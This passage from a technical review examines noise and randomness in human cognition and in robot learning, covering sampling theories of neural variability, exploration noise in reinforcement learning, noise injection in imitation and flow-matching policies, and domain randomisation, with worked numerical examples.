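The model also implies that sampling is slow. Orbán and colleagues estimate that voltages give a new independent sample every few tens of milliseconds, while spike counts take hundreds. At one sample every 20 milliseconds, a person who decides within 200 milliseconds has 10 samples, which gives the estimate for the cup a standard error of 0.14. The estimate could be more precise if many cells represented the same feature, because the brain would then get several samples at once.

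### Random errors in human judgement

When people choose twice between the same two gambles of similar value, they reverse their preference about a quarter of the time, according to Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*. Sanborn and colleagues attribute most of this variability to computational noise, which arises in the reasoning itself. Slips of the finger are not the main cause, because they should be just as common when one gamble is clearly better, yet people are then inconsistent only about 2% to 5% of the time.

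The best evidence for computational noise comes from *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016). On each trial, people watched between 2 and 16 tilted striped patterns at about three a second, then said which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped, so no single pattern was enough to identify the deck. An ideal reasoner would add up the evidence from all the patterns.

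People did worse than the ideal reasoner. They were right more often after longer sequences, because the evidence built up faster than their errors in weighing it. But the variability of their choices around the ideal reasoner's, measured in units of evidence, also grew with the number of patterns. Errors in choosing a button can't be the main cause, because people pressed only one button per trial, so those errors would not grow with the number of patterns. Poor eyesight alone could explain so many mistakes only if people needed a tilt difference of about 20° to tell two patterns apart reliably, and a separate test put their threshold at 2.4°. In a model that allowed for all three sources, the reasoning stage accounted for 89% of the excess variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

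Drugowitsch and colleagues then showed 18 people the same sequences more than once without telling them. A fixed bias, such as giving too much weight to the latest pattern, would produce the same wrong answer each time, while random errors would produce different answers. Fixed biases accounted for 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. The remaining two-thirds or so came from something that changed between showings, which with two decks made people lose about 30% of the information in each pattern.

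"Random" here means unrelated to the stimulus and to any stable habit. The researchers found little sign of slow drifts and only a small effect of the previous trial. But a deterministic process that began each trial in a different state would also have counted as random.

Sampling could cause such errors, since a few samples give an imprecise answer. Drugowitsch and colleagues leave the question open, listing sampling as one possible cause. They also suggest that the memory of earlier patterns may degrade over time, or that people may be unable to fully process patterns that arrive so quickly. Showing the patterns faster should reduce errors if fading memory causes them and increase them if limited processing does.

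Whatever their cause, the errors reduced accuracy considerably. In a related task, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, found that people were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% for optimal reasoning given the limits of their eyesight.

Sanborn and colleagues base their case for sampling on the pattern of the variability. In one experiment they describe, people tried to press a key every three seconds, and one of them did so 1,000 times. The time between presses usually changed only a little but sometimes changed a great deal. A bell curve would put the most extreme changes three standard deviations from the average, but they were about five away. People also stayed too slow or too fast for long stretches, and large changes tended to follow large changes.

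A plain Metropolis–Hastings sampler explains the long stretches better than the jumps. Sanborn and colleagues therefore propose running several chains at once. One chain samples from the true distribution, and the others sample from flattened copies of it, where moving between peaks is easier. When two chains swap places, the guess jumps. This algorithm produced all three features of the key presses, although it may need a heavy-tailed distribution to match the largest changes. It also predicted most people's guesses about future prices better than models without sampling did.

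The algorithm also explains why people struggle to name heights at random. Successive heights are too close together and tend to keep rising or falling, as they would in a sampler that moves in small steps. The heights still roughly follow the true distribution in the population.

Sampling deserves to be taken seriously because one mechanism reproduces so many patterns, but each pattern has other possible causes. Models in which evidence accumulates over time can produce the long-lasting correlations if they include computational noise. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* explains without sampling why recent events influence people's predictions, by assuming that precise inference takes mental resources. Fatigue or wandering attention could also slow a person's key presses for minutes at a time. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has applied their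 sampler to the tasks that revealed computational noise in perception, including the card task.

### Reasoning about uncertainty without samples

The main alternative to sampling is the probabilistic population code, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this scheme, each cell in a row responds most strongly to a different position of the cup. When the person sees the cup, the cells tuned to positions near it fire most, so activity across the row forms a hill. The centre of the hill gives the estimated position, and more spikes mean greater certainty.

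This makes it easy to combine the senses, because the cells only have to add. In the earlier example, vision located the cup twice as precisely as touch, which could correspond to 40 spikes from vision and 10 from touch. Adding the two hills gives vision a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, which is the best weight for this case.

The population holds the whole distribution at once, so it doesn't have to draw samples. Variability still matters, because adding spikes is the right operation only if the cells' firing varies roughly as a Poisson process does. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) therefore describes variability as a vital part of the theory. But it is vital in a weaker sense than in sampling, because if the cells were more reliable, the brain would need a different rule for combining them and would get a better estimate.

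The two theories seem to make different predictions, but both can describe the same spikes. In a population code of this type, the variance of a cell's response stays proportional to its average, whereas a sampler can change one without the other. Orbán and colleagues found that contrast changes variability separately from the average, which favours sampling. However, *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) showed that a sampler's output can also be read as a population code. The sampler draws guesses about many features of an image, and an observer who wants to know only the tilt of a pattern can treat the resulting spikes as a hill of the kind described above.

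*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) argues that a scientist's ability to decode probabilities from cells is not enough to show that the brain represents them. Under its stricter test, the cells should represent uncertainty in the same way whatever caused it, such as dim light or a blurred outline, and the representation should help the animal learn new tasks. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) brought together researchers who disagree about how the brain encodes probabilities. It compared sampling and population codes with a third scheme, in which firing rates stand for averages of various functions of the unknown quantity, and described all three in a common mathematical language. No experiment since appears to have decided between them.

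Beck and colleagues question whether noise causes much of the variability in behaviour. In their example, a politician receives weekly approval ratings from two companies, one that polls 900 people and one that polls 100. If true support stays at 60%, the best combination gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9, and the result typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points. If the politician instead weights the two polls equally, the result varies by about 2.6 points. The extra variation comes from a fixed but mistaken rule, because no randomness enters after the polls.

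They argue that the brain must use mistaken rules because the world is too complicated to model exactly. In a simulated network that combined sight and hearing, adding cells averaged out the random timing of spikes until it hardly mattered, but it did not help a network that gave too much weight to the less reliable sense.

The repeated sequences in the card task limit this argument. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same patterns, so on its own it could explain only the consistent third of the shortfall. A mistaken rule can still turn a small fluctuation inside the brain into a large one, as the simple average does with the errors of the smaller poll, and Drugowitsch's method would count the result as random. The two accounts could also both be true, since a sampler with a wrong model of the world would make both consistent and random errors.

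### Whether a sampler needs physical noise

If the brain does sample, it needs activity that varies in the right proportions, but the theory specifies almost nothing about where that variation comes from. Orbán and colleagues deliberately leave open which circuits produce the samples. Hoyer and Hyvärinen point out that cortical cells are fairly reliable in isolation and highly variable in an intact brain, which suggests that the network generates much of the variability. Beck and colleagues note that chaotic networks can produce spikes that look almost random. Antic and colleagues suggest that a physical source of variation, the unpredictable failure of spikes to reach a cell's outer branches, could make two competing networks easier to tell apart, but this is speculation.

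The number of samples in each category matters more than their unpredictability. To draw an independent sample for the cup, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "empty" if it is below 0.7. If it used the evenly spaced numbers 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, exactly 7 of the 10 would fall below 0.7, and the estimate would have no error. Even spacing is harder to arrange when there are many unknowns, which is one reason statisticians use random draws. They generate these draws with pseudorandom numbers, as do engineers who build generative policies, which start each robot action from a random draw.

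Removing the variation altogether would change the result. In Langevin sampling, another algorithm that the textbook maps onto nerve cells, a cell's voltage climbs towards a more probable hypothesis while noise moves it randomly. Without the noise, it climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. In the example of the five places, it would settle on the middle one and give no indication of the other four. However, the textbook also describes a noiseless circuit that still represents uncertainty. It approximates the posterior with a bell curve, finds the peak by the same climb, and works out the curve's width from the cell's inputs. The result is only approximate, as it is with a short run of samples.

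The sampling theory therefore supports at most the variability reading of premise 2. A brain that sampled would need variation, but not necessarily molecular randomness, and a different brain or machine could represent uncertainty without sampling.

### How much of the evidence concerns movement

Very little of the evidence for sampling concerns skilled movement. The recordings come from the visual cortex, often in animals that were anaesthetised or only watching a screen, and the behavioural experiments mostly involve gambles, prices, numbers and decks of cards. The key-pressing task is the closest to a skilled movement, but it tests a sense of time more than control of the hand. Sanborn and colleagues themselves say that too much noise is harmful when someone has to press the right pedal in traffic or place a foot on a stair.

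People take uncertainty into account when they move, for example by gripping an unpredictable load more tightly, but this shows only that the brain represents uncertainty in some form. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) describe people's sensorimotor judgements as typically near-optimal and their more cognitive judgements as biased. Near-optimal judgements leave less error for sampling to explain, although a brain that drew many samples would also make near-optimal judgements.

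The evidence from movement fits Beck's account at least as well. In an experiment that Beck and colleagues discuss, monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes. Errors in estimating the target's speed, direction and timing accounted for 92% of the variability in their eye movements, so the motor side added little. Beck and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' visual system was poorly suited to the artificial dots on the screen. Limbs are harder to control than eyes, and the brain can only approximate how they move. Beck and colleagues expect much of the variability in reaching to come from those approximations at the planning stage, which agrees with the recordings by Churchland and colleagues. If they are right, a better internal model of the arm would improve a person's reaching more than any change in the amount of noise.

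## Randomness that engineers put into robot learning

Engineers can change every random number that a robot's software uses, whereas nobody can replace the noise in a bird's brain with computed numbers. Noise injection means deliberately adding random numbers to a policy's actions, inputs, parameters or training targets. Because a program supplies these numbers, engineers can remove them from one stage of learning and measure any drop in the robot's performance.

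| Where the random numbers enter | What they are for | Whether they remain after training |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's actions during trial and error | Finding better movements | Usually not |
| The policy's parameters during trial and error | Finding better movements, with steadier variation | Usually not |
| A person's movements during a demonstration | Recording how to recover from errors | No |
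| The starting vector of a generative policy | Learning a range of actions and picking one | Usually |

Engineers also randomise the simulators in which robots train, which is a separate technique called domain randomisation.

### Random actions during trial and error

A robot that learns from a score has to vary its actions. In Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for robots, the action is

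a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) × ε)

Here s is the situation, μ(s) is the action the policy currently prefers, σ(s) is the amount of variation, and ε is a fresh draw from a bell curve with a spread of 1. The function tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. The computer stores the action the robot took, so the learner can trace its own variations, as the songbird in Zai's model can.

A policy that maximises reward alone tends to shrink σ as soon as it finds something that works, and then it discovers nothing better. SAC counteracts this with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random:

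J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αHₜ)]

Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's choice at time t, which measures how spread out the choice is, and α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. For a bell curve, halving the spread lowers the entropy by 0.69. If α is 0.1, halving the spread therefore benefits the policy only if it adds more than 0.069 to the reward at that step. SAC can adjust α automatically to hold the entropy near a target. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, set a target that corresponds to a spread of roughly 0.09 for each of the four numbers that control a simulated arm.

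The noise ε in SAC is white noise, so each draw is independent of the last. Suppose each action moves the gripper by a random amount with a spread of 1 centimetre. After 50 actions the gripper is typically only about 7 centimetres (√50) from where it started, because most of the steps cancel out. If the robot repeated its first random step 50 times, the gripper would typically end up 50 centimetres away. Something similar happens with a heavy limb, because each push barely gets it moving before another opposes it. Without friction, 50 independent pushes typically move a mass about a sixth as far as a single push of the same size held for the same time.

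Coloured noise lies between these extremes. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so a larger β means slower fluctuations. White noise has β = 0, pink noise 1 and red noise 2. The three have the same spread in each draw and differ only in how successive draws are related. López and Cruz drove the arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's greatest distance from its start averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red, and a measure of jerkiness fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red.

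*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared white, red, pink and other noise on many simulated control problems and recommended pink as the default. *Colored Noise in PPO* reports that correlated noise also beats white noise in PPO, another popular algorithm.

In harder tasks, though, exploring farther rarely made the robot learn better. López and Cruz trained 6,000 policies in simulation, testing 50 ways of exploring on four tasks, with 30 repetitions of each combination. When the arm only had to reach a point, constant pink or red noise raised the success rate averaged over training from 55% to about 66%. When it had to push a block, only two of the 48 coloured-noise strategies beat white noise, and two did worse. When it had to pick up a block, it learned more slowly with 15 of them than with white noise. When a robot hand had to turn a block, there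 was no significant difference. No strategy ended training with a significantly higher success rate than white noise.

López and Cruz suggest that slowly changing noise keeps a gripper open or closed for long periods, so the robot seldom discovers a grasp. Their algorithm also relabelled failed attempts as successes at whatever the arm had achieved. This probably reduced the need to hit the target by luck, which is what wide exploration helps with most. The clearest advantage of red noise was that it produced smoother exploratory movements, with about a third as much jerk as those from white noise. Jerky commands can shake and wear out a physical robot, but López and Cruz computed jerk from simulated commands and did not test a real arm.

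López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) report in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* that the speed of babies' spontaneous movements fluctuates like coloured noise, with a β that increases with age. Giving a simulated learner noise whose β rose similarly, from 0.7 to 0.9, could make learning more efficient, though López and Cruz describe it as only marginally better than the best fixed colour. If that small gain is real, it came from reproducing the statistics of infant movement with a random-number program, without the biology that produces them.

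Two other methods also stop variations from cancelling over time. One adds random numbers to the policy's parameters and leaves them fixed for a while, so that the robot consistently follows a slightly different policy. The other, state-dependent exploration, makes the variation a random function of the robot's situation. The robot then deviates in the same way whenever it returns to the same situation, until the program draws a new function. Researchers have used state-dependent exploration to train real robots directly. In López and Cruz's comparison, it was smoother than white noise but learned the least efficiently of all 50 strategies. They drew a new function only once per attempt, and a different interval might have worked better.

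### Bodies with many muscles

Noise can also cancel between muscles. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, worked this out for a joint with n actuators that share a fixed total strength equally. If one actuator doing all the work would give the joint's force a spread of σ, the n actuators together give it a spread of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 25 independent actuators, the force varies only a fifth as much as with one, so the joint hardly moves and the learner finds out little. With ρ = 0.5 it varies 0.72 times as much. This is the same arithmetic by which nerve cells average away their errors. Correlation is a drawback when the aim is a precise signal and an advantage when the aim is to move. Making each actuator noisier only helps up to a point, because no actuator can exceed its maximum force.

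Opposing muscles make the problem worse. *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chiappa, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an elbow with one muscle that bends it and one that straightens it. Independent noise strengthens or weakens both muscles together half the time, and the two changes then largely cancel. If the noise instead strengthens one muscle whenever it weakens the other by the same amount, the variance of the elbow's acceleration is twice what independent noise produces. Muscles also respond slowly, and one that takes about 30 milliseconds to respond passes on only about a quarter of a command that oscillates 20 times a second.

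In simulated human bodies, independent Gaussian noise soon stops covering the range of possible actions and often makes opposing muscles contract rigidly against each other, according to *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026). *MSK-Bench* (2026), which compares methods for controlling full-body muscle models, also describes stiff joints as the typical result.

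Chiappa and colleagues address this by adding noise to the last hidden layer of the policy network as well as to the muscle commands. The noise in that layer passes through the network's learned weights, so muscles that the policy uses together also vary together. On a simulated humanoid, training with this noise earned 18% more reward than training with independent noise. On four simpler walking bodies, it did about as well as pink noise and state-dependent exploration. In simulated muscle-driven arms and hands, it earned more reward in most tasks, and the resulting policies used 20% to 60% less energy. *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) describes a contest in which the second-placed table-tennis entry used a similar idea, with noise that varied whole groups of muscles in the hand, arm, torso and pelvis.

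Schumacher and colleagues' own method hardly uses random numbers to generate its movements. A simple controller turns muscle lengths into commands, and a learning rule strengthens the connections between changes that tend to follow one another. If pulling on one muscle stretches another, the controller soon coordinates the two. Within seconds it produces large, varied movements of the whole body. The controller takes over from the policy at random moments, and each attempt starts from a slightly different random position. The body amplifies these small differences enough to keep the controller from settling into one pattern. Policies trained this way learned to control a 50-muscle arm and a 120-muscle ostrich in fewer attempts than earlier methods needed. Chaos in a body can therefore supply much of the variation that engineers usually get from a random-number generator.

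A human body has far more muscles than joints, so many changes in muscle activity leave the forces on the joints the same. In *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, Kong and Oishi (2026) describe a program that calculates, for each group of muscles, which changes have this property over the next fiftieth of a second and adds noise only in those directions. They tested it on a simulated body with 700 muscles that had to copy 24 recorded human movements, including squats, jogging and jumps.

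With recordings that the researchers had adjusted to suit the muscles, the noise cut the practice needed to complete a movement for the first time from 11.0 to 8.1 million samples. With unadjusted recordings, six of the 24 policies trained without the extra noise collapsed late in training, and none of those trained with it did. If the noise stayed strong in the middle of training, ordinary exploration eventually outperformed it. If the noise did not return near the end, temporary collapses were about three times as frequent. People's movements also vary most in dimensions that do not affect the task, and Kong and Oishi's result suggests how such variation could be useful during learning, but it does not show that people use it in this way.

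*Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) points out that correlated noise is not guaranteed to outperform plain noise for muscles either, and that the designer has to impose the correlation from outside. The problem is also smaller for most robots. Kong and Oishi count about 30 actuated joints in a motor-driven humanoid, instead of 700 muscles. A joint with its own motor also has no opposing actuator to cancel its noise. Programs that train many simulated robots in parallel typically still use independent Gaussian noise.

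### Noise while a person demonstrates

A robot that learns by copying a person can make small errors that lead it into situations its demonstrations didn't cover, a problem called covariate shift. In 2017 Laskey and colleagues proposed a remedy called DART. While a person steers the robot, a computer adds noise to the commands, so the arm keeps drifting and the person keeps correcting it. The robot learns to copy the corrections but not the noise.

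If the noise pushes the hand 2 centimetres to the left on its way to the cup, the recording will include a correction to the right from a position that a clean demonstration would never have reached. The noise works best if it is about as large as the errors the robot will make. Too little leaves the robot without examples of recovery, and too much makes the task difficult for the person. Once the robot has learned, it runs without the added noise. This fits the tolerance reading, since the noise helps in training only because the robot will later make mistakes. Planned pushes in various directions could serve the same purpose, though the person might begin to anticipate them.

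### How a generative policy turns noise into an action

Copying is also difficult when demonstrators do different things in the same situation. Suppose half steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A policy that minimises the squared error will output the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle.

Engineers adopted generative policies partly to solve this problem. A generative policy produces an action by transforming a random starting vector, as diffusion and flow models do. The version called flow matching works as follows.

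1. Take a demonstrated action a for a situation o, and draw a vector z of random numbers.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: I = t × a + (1 − t) × z.
3. Train a network b to point from the noise to the action, by minimising the average of |b(I, t, o) − (a − z)|².
4. To act, draw a new z and follow the network's directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. The result is the action.

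In the obstacle example, the mixture at t = 0 is pure noise, with no information about which side the demonstrator took, so the best prediction points towards the average. Later, a positive mixture is more likely to have come from a demonstration on the right, so the network points to the right. A perfectly trained network that starts at 0.5 and takes nine steps first falls to 0.34 and then rises to 1. If it starts at −0.5, it ends at −1. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the robot hits the obstacle.

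The policy draws random numbers only once per action, and every later step is deterministic. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that the network averages directions in the same way as a regression policy averages actions. The policy can produce different actions in the same situation only because it can begin from different random starting points.

### Whether the noise explains the success

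Generative policies have performed very well in robotics, and a popular explanation was that they capture several valid actions where regression averages them. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) on 28 common benchmarks, with inputs ranging from joint positions to camera images and language instructions. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network than the regression policy. Pan and colleagues gave both the same network, and turned a flow policy into a regression policy by setting its noise and time inputs to zero.

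With equal networks, the flow policy and the regression policy performed about equally on most tasks. The flow policy's success rate was more than 5% higher on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another. The choice of network affected performance far more than the choice between generation and regression.

The next experiment changed only the starting vector of trained flow policies. The vector was random, as usual, in one version and always zero in another. In the third, the robot carried out the average of the actions from 64 random starting vectors.

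| Task | Random start | Start at zero | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (a series of household subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (a precise insertion) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Starting at zero or averaging would cause a crash in the obstacle example. In these experiments, they lowered performance by at most four percentage points, so the policies cannot have been choosing between widely separated actions. Pan and colleagues drew many actions in situations they had picked for their ambiguity, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could pass on either side, and found a single cluster each time.

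Some of the flow policy's remaining advantage might come from subtler variety in the demonstrations. To check, Pan and colleagues recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started at zero, so that each situation had only one right action. With the original human demonstrations, the flow policy succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. With the new ones, they succeeded 72% and 64% of the time. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety could explain a good part of it, though Pan and colleagues conclude that variety does not explain the gap because some of it remained. The comparison is also imperfect, since a neural network's demonstrations differ from a person's in other ways.

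In all three tasks, Pan and colleagues found that regression policies responded more sharply than flow policies to small changes in what the robot sees. This counts against another explanation, that taking many steps lets a flow policy respond more sharply to such changes.

### Noise in training and none when running

Flow policies differ from regression in three ways. They learn a whole distribution of actions, they receive random numbers during training, and they build the action in several steps, with a training target for each step. Pan and colleagues built policies with only some of these features. Adding only the training noise to regression made no difference, and adding only the extra steps made it worse. Adding both made it perform as well as the flow policy, even though the combined policy did not learn a distribution.

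They call this combination the minimal iterative policy. Its network π takes the situation, a draft action and a time, and learns by minimising the average of

|π(o, 0, 0) − a|² + |π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a|²

The first term trains the network to predict the action from the situation alone. The second trains it to recover the action from a slightly corrupted copy. When the robot runs, the network makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back in to get the final action. The network uses no random numbers at this stage and takes two steps, compared with nine for the flow policy.

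For LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 tasks, Pan and colleagues took π0, a large pretrained model that controls robots from images and instructions, and trained it further in each of the three ways. They list results for four groups of tasks. On the hardest group, the two-step policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, the flow policy 81.6% and regression with squared error 78.0%. On the other three, all the policies were within five percentage points of each other. In three difficult tests outside LIBERO, the two-step policy had average success rates of 46%, 69% and 88%, compared with 40%, 73% and 70% for the flow policy.

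The noise probably helps because the network's first guess is never perfect. If the second step had trained only on perfect actions, it would not have learned what to do with a flawed one. The random numbers give it practice on a range of flawed guesses, much as DART gives a robot practice at returning to its path, a comparison Pan and colleagues also make. They found that when they pushed the robot into unfamiliar situations, the flow and two-step policies produced actions closer to the kind an expert would take. They could not explain why, and errors on held-out demonstrations did not predict which policies would succeed.

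These results come from simulations, and most of the benchmarks test one task at a time. LIBERO is an exception, but π0 had already learned from noise before Pan and colleagues trained its regression version, so that comparison does not show how a large model would do if it never saw any noise. Demonstrations also contain so much detail that two people rarely take different actions in nearly identical situations, but larger collections could contain more such conflicts. Pan and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to large-scale pretraining, long tasks and further training by reinforcement learning.

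### Tasks with more than one right action

Later work supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion on the standard benchmarks but shows its limits on tasks with several right actions. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) estimated how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain for each situation. Their method found the correct number on four artificial navigation tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes. On the standard simulation benchmarks, it found between 1.00 and 1.23 actions per situation. Push-T, which researchers had often used to illustrate multiple solutions, had at most 1.07.

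Regression averaged the routes on the four navigation tasks and never succeeded. It also scored zero when a real surgical robot had to grasp tissue, which the demonstrators had done in two ways. A policy that could represent both ways, but had settled on one during training, still succeeded 85% of the time. The robot had to commit to a valid grasp but did not have to choose between grasps at random.

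Datres and colleagues also show that a random start has a drawback. A network whose output changes smoothly has to pass through the space between two valid actions, so some starting vectors lead to invalid actions, just as a start of 0 leads into the obstacle. The alternative is an output that changes very abruptly, which is hard to learn. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the generative policies found nearly all of the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

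To use randomness only where it helps, Jia and colleagues designed a policy that starts from a blend of the robot's recent movements and random noise. A small network sets the proportions for each situation, adding more noise where the demonstrations diverge. They tested the policy on eight simulated and four physical tasks, including picking up a cup by either its rim or its handle. On the physical robots, the policy improved average success by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 milliseconds to 5. In simulated tasks with several options, a version that always started from recent movements kept to one option and was unreliable, sometimes stopping at an obstacle. That version is not plain regression, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the noise. The trials on physical robots were also few, with 10 per policy for the cup.

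Jia and colleagues found that noise slowed learning when only one action was right, and that more noise slowed it further. On two simpler tasks, however, their policy with noise learned faster than the version without it. They suggest that a little noise lets the network represent small differences between demonstrations, which a policy with no random input has to treat as errors.

### Randomness after training

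In the obstacle example, a robot that always started at 0.5 would always pass on the right and never crash. For a single attempt at a task, an arbitrary but fixed choice between two good actions is therefore as good as a random one. During training, however, the policy needs many different values of z to learn what to do with each.

The same is true of most exploration noise. SAC varies its actions while it learns, but López and Cruz measured success with the noise switched off, using only the preferred action μ(s), which they describe as the version that runs on the robot. Kong and Oishi kept a random input in their policies, and the best combination completed 98.5% of test runs. They did not compare this with a fixed input, so it is unclear whether the randomness helped.

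There are still reasons to want random actions from a finished robot. If a fixed choice fails, repeating it in the same situation will fail again, while a new random draw might succeed. An opponent in a game can learn to predict a robot that always does the same thing. Variety is also useful if the robot is going to keep learning. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) aims to improve a trained policy by reinforcement learning without losing the different behaviours it learned from demonstrations. The method assumes that an engineer can steer the policy by choosing its starting vector instead of drawing it at random.

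A trained robot can also vary its behavior without any random input. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times on the kitchen benchmark and recorded the order in which it completed the subtasks. Policies without random inputs produced about as many different orders as the flow policy with random starts, because small differences in the situation led them to act differently.

Robot learning therefore gives some support to premise 2 of the argument for delay, that skilled behaviour needs useful noise, but mostly at the training stage. The noise comes from numbers that a program computes. López and Cruz gave every exploration strategy the same seeds, the starting values for that computation, so that differences in luck would not distort the comparison.

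## Domain randomisation: training for a world that is not known exactly

Domain randomisation alters the world in which the robot practises, whereas the noise described in the previous section alters the robot's actions or the examples its network learns from. Engineers train the policy in many simulated worlds whose physics and appearance vary at random, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them.

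Let ξ stand for one full set of a simulator's parameters, such as the friction of the floor, the mass of the arm, the delay before a command takes effect and the colour of the light. The engineer chooses a distribution p(ξ), usually a range for each parameter, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, ξ)], ξ ~ p(ξ)

J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π in world ξ, ~ means "drawn at random from", and E is the average over all the worlds. Nobody can simulate every possible world, so the computer estimates the average from a large sample.

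### What a humanoid project randomises

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a typical set of ranges in *Humanoid SRL*. They mounted an extra arm on the neck or back of a humanoid robot, trained its controllers in 4,096 parallel simulations, then used them on the physical robot without further training.

| What varies | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Measured joint angle | Random error with a spread of 0.035 radians (2°) |
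| Measured joint speed | Random error with a spread of 0.03 radians a second |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds |
| Motor strength | 95% to 105% of the standard value |
| Stiffness and damping of the joint controllers | 90% to 110% |
| Mass | 90% to 110% |
| Gravity | 90% to 110% |
| Friction | 50% to 100% |

Most rows describe a way that a physical robot or its surroundings can differ from the model. For example, a 2° error at the shoulder moves the end of the 83-centimetre extra arm by about 3 centimetres. The gravity row is an exception, because gravity varies by less than 1% over the Earth's surface. The range in that row probably stands in for other errors in the forces on the robot.

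### Hidden values that stay the same

Liu and colleagues draw each value once at the start of an episode (one attempt at the task), unless they specify otherwise. A simulated robot with a weak motor therefore has a weak motor for the whole attempt, and a policy with a memory of recent events can detect this and adapt. Engineers usually redraw sensor error at every reading, because a real sensor's error keeps changing.

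Suppose a robot lifts a cup that weighs 3 newtons by pressing one finger against each side. If each finger presses with a force of F newtons and the coefficient of friction between finger and cup is μ, the two fingers together can support 2μF newtons. Each finger must therefore press with at least 1.5/μ newtons. That is 1.5 newtons for a dry cup with μ = 1, and 7.5 newtons for a wet one with μ = 0.2.

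Now suppose the simulator draws μ evenly between 0.2 and 1 for each attempt, and the policy has to use the same force for every cup. The reward falls by 1 for each newton of force, because squeezing might crush the cup, and by 100 for a drop. The best force is then 7.5 newtons, which holds every cup. If a drop lowers the reward by only 10, the best force is 4.3 newtons, and the robot drops 18% of the cups. A policy with the best average reward can therefore fail often. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes versions of the method that maximise reward in the worst cases instead, which makes sense when failures are serious but otherwise gives up performance unnecessarily.

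A policy with memory can do better. It first grips the cup with 2 newtons and pulls gently upwards while the cup is still on the table. If μ is 0.5, the fingers start to slide when the pull reaches 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 newtons. The policy can work out μ from this, calculate that the cup needs a grip of 3 newtons, and use 3.3 to leave a margin. If the cup rises without sliding, μ is at least 0.75 and 2 newtons are enough. Over the range of cups, the force averages about 3.4 newtons, less than half the 7.5 newtons of the cautious grip, and the robot drops none of them.

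This works because the friction stays the same throughout the attempt. If it changed at random within the same range many times a second, a grip of 3.3 newtons would be too weak 32% of the time. Any measurement of the friction would be out of date at once, so the robot would have to grip with 7.5 newtons. Noise in nerves and muscles is mostly like this rapidly changing friction. Whether a synapse releases a packet on one spike hardly predicts whether it will on the next. A nervous system can average such noise away, but it can't learn the noise's value and correct for it.

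Real policies infer hidden values in a similar way, but they learn how to do it instead of following a formula. Liu and colleagues trained two policies together, a teacher and a student. The teacher received exact information from the simulator, including the strength of every motor. The student received only the robot's own sensor readings and a record of recent joint positions and actions, and learned to act like the teacher. That record can reveal a weak motor, because the joint moves less than the actions should have moved it. In simulation, the student earned 96% as much reward as the teacher without receiving the exact values.

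He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that infers the properties of its surroundings from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. They also describe a humanoid that walked outdoors using a network trained on records of observations and actions from randomised simulations. The network's parameters did not change while the robot walked, so it adapted using only its memory of recent events.

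The humanoid in *AdaptManip* (Byrd, Baek and colleagues, 2026) has a problem similar to the one with the cup. Its rubber hands have no moving fingers, so it can hold a box only by pressing from both sides. The box often blocks the camera's view while the robot carries it, so a network with memory estimates the box's position from the available images and the robot's joint readings. During training, the robot lost reward when its hands slid along the box. Training also included failures, and the robot learned to pick the box up again after dropping it.

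### How the method developed

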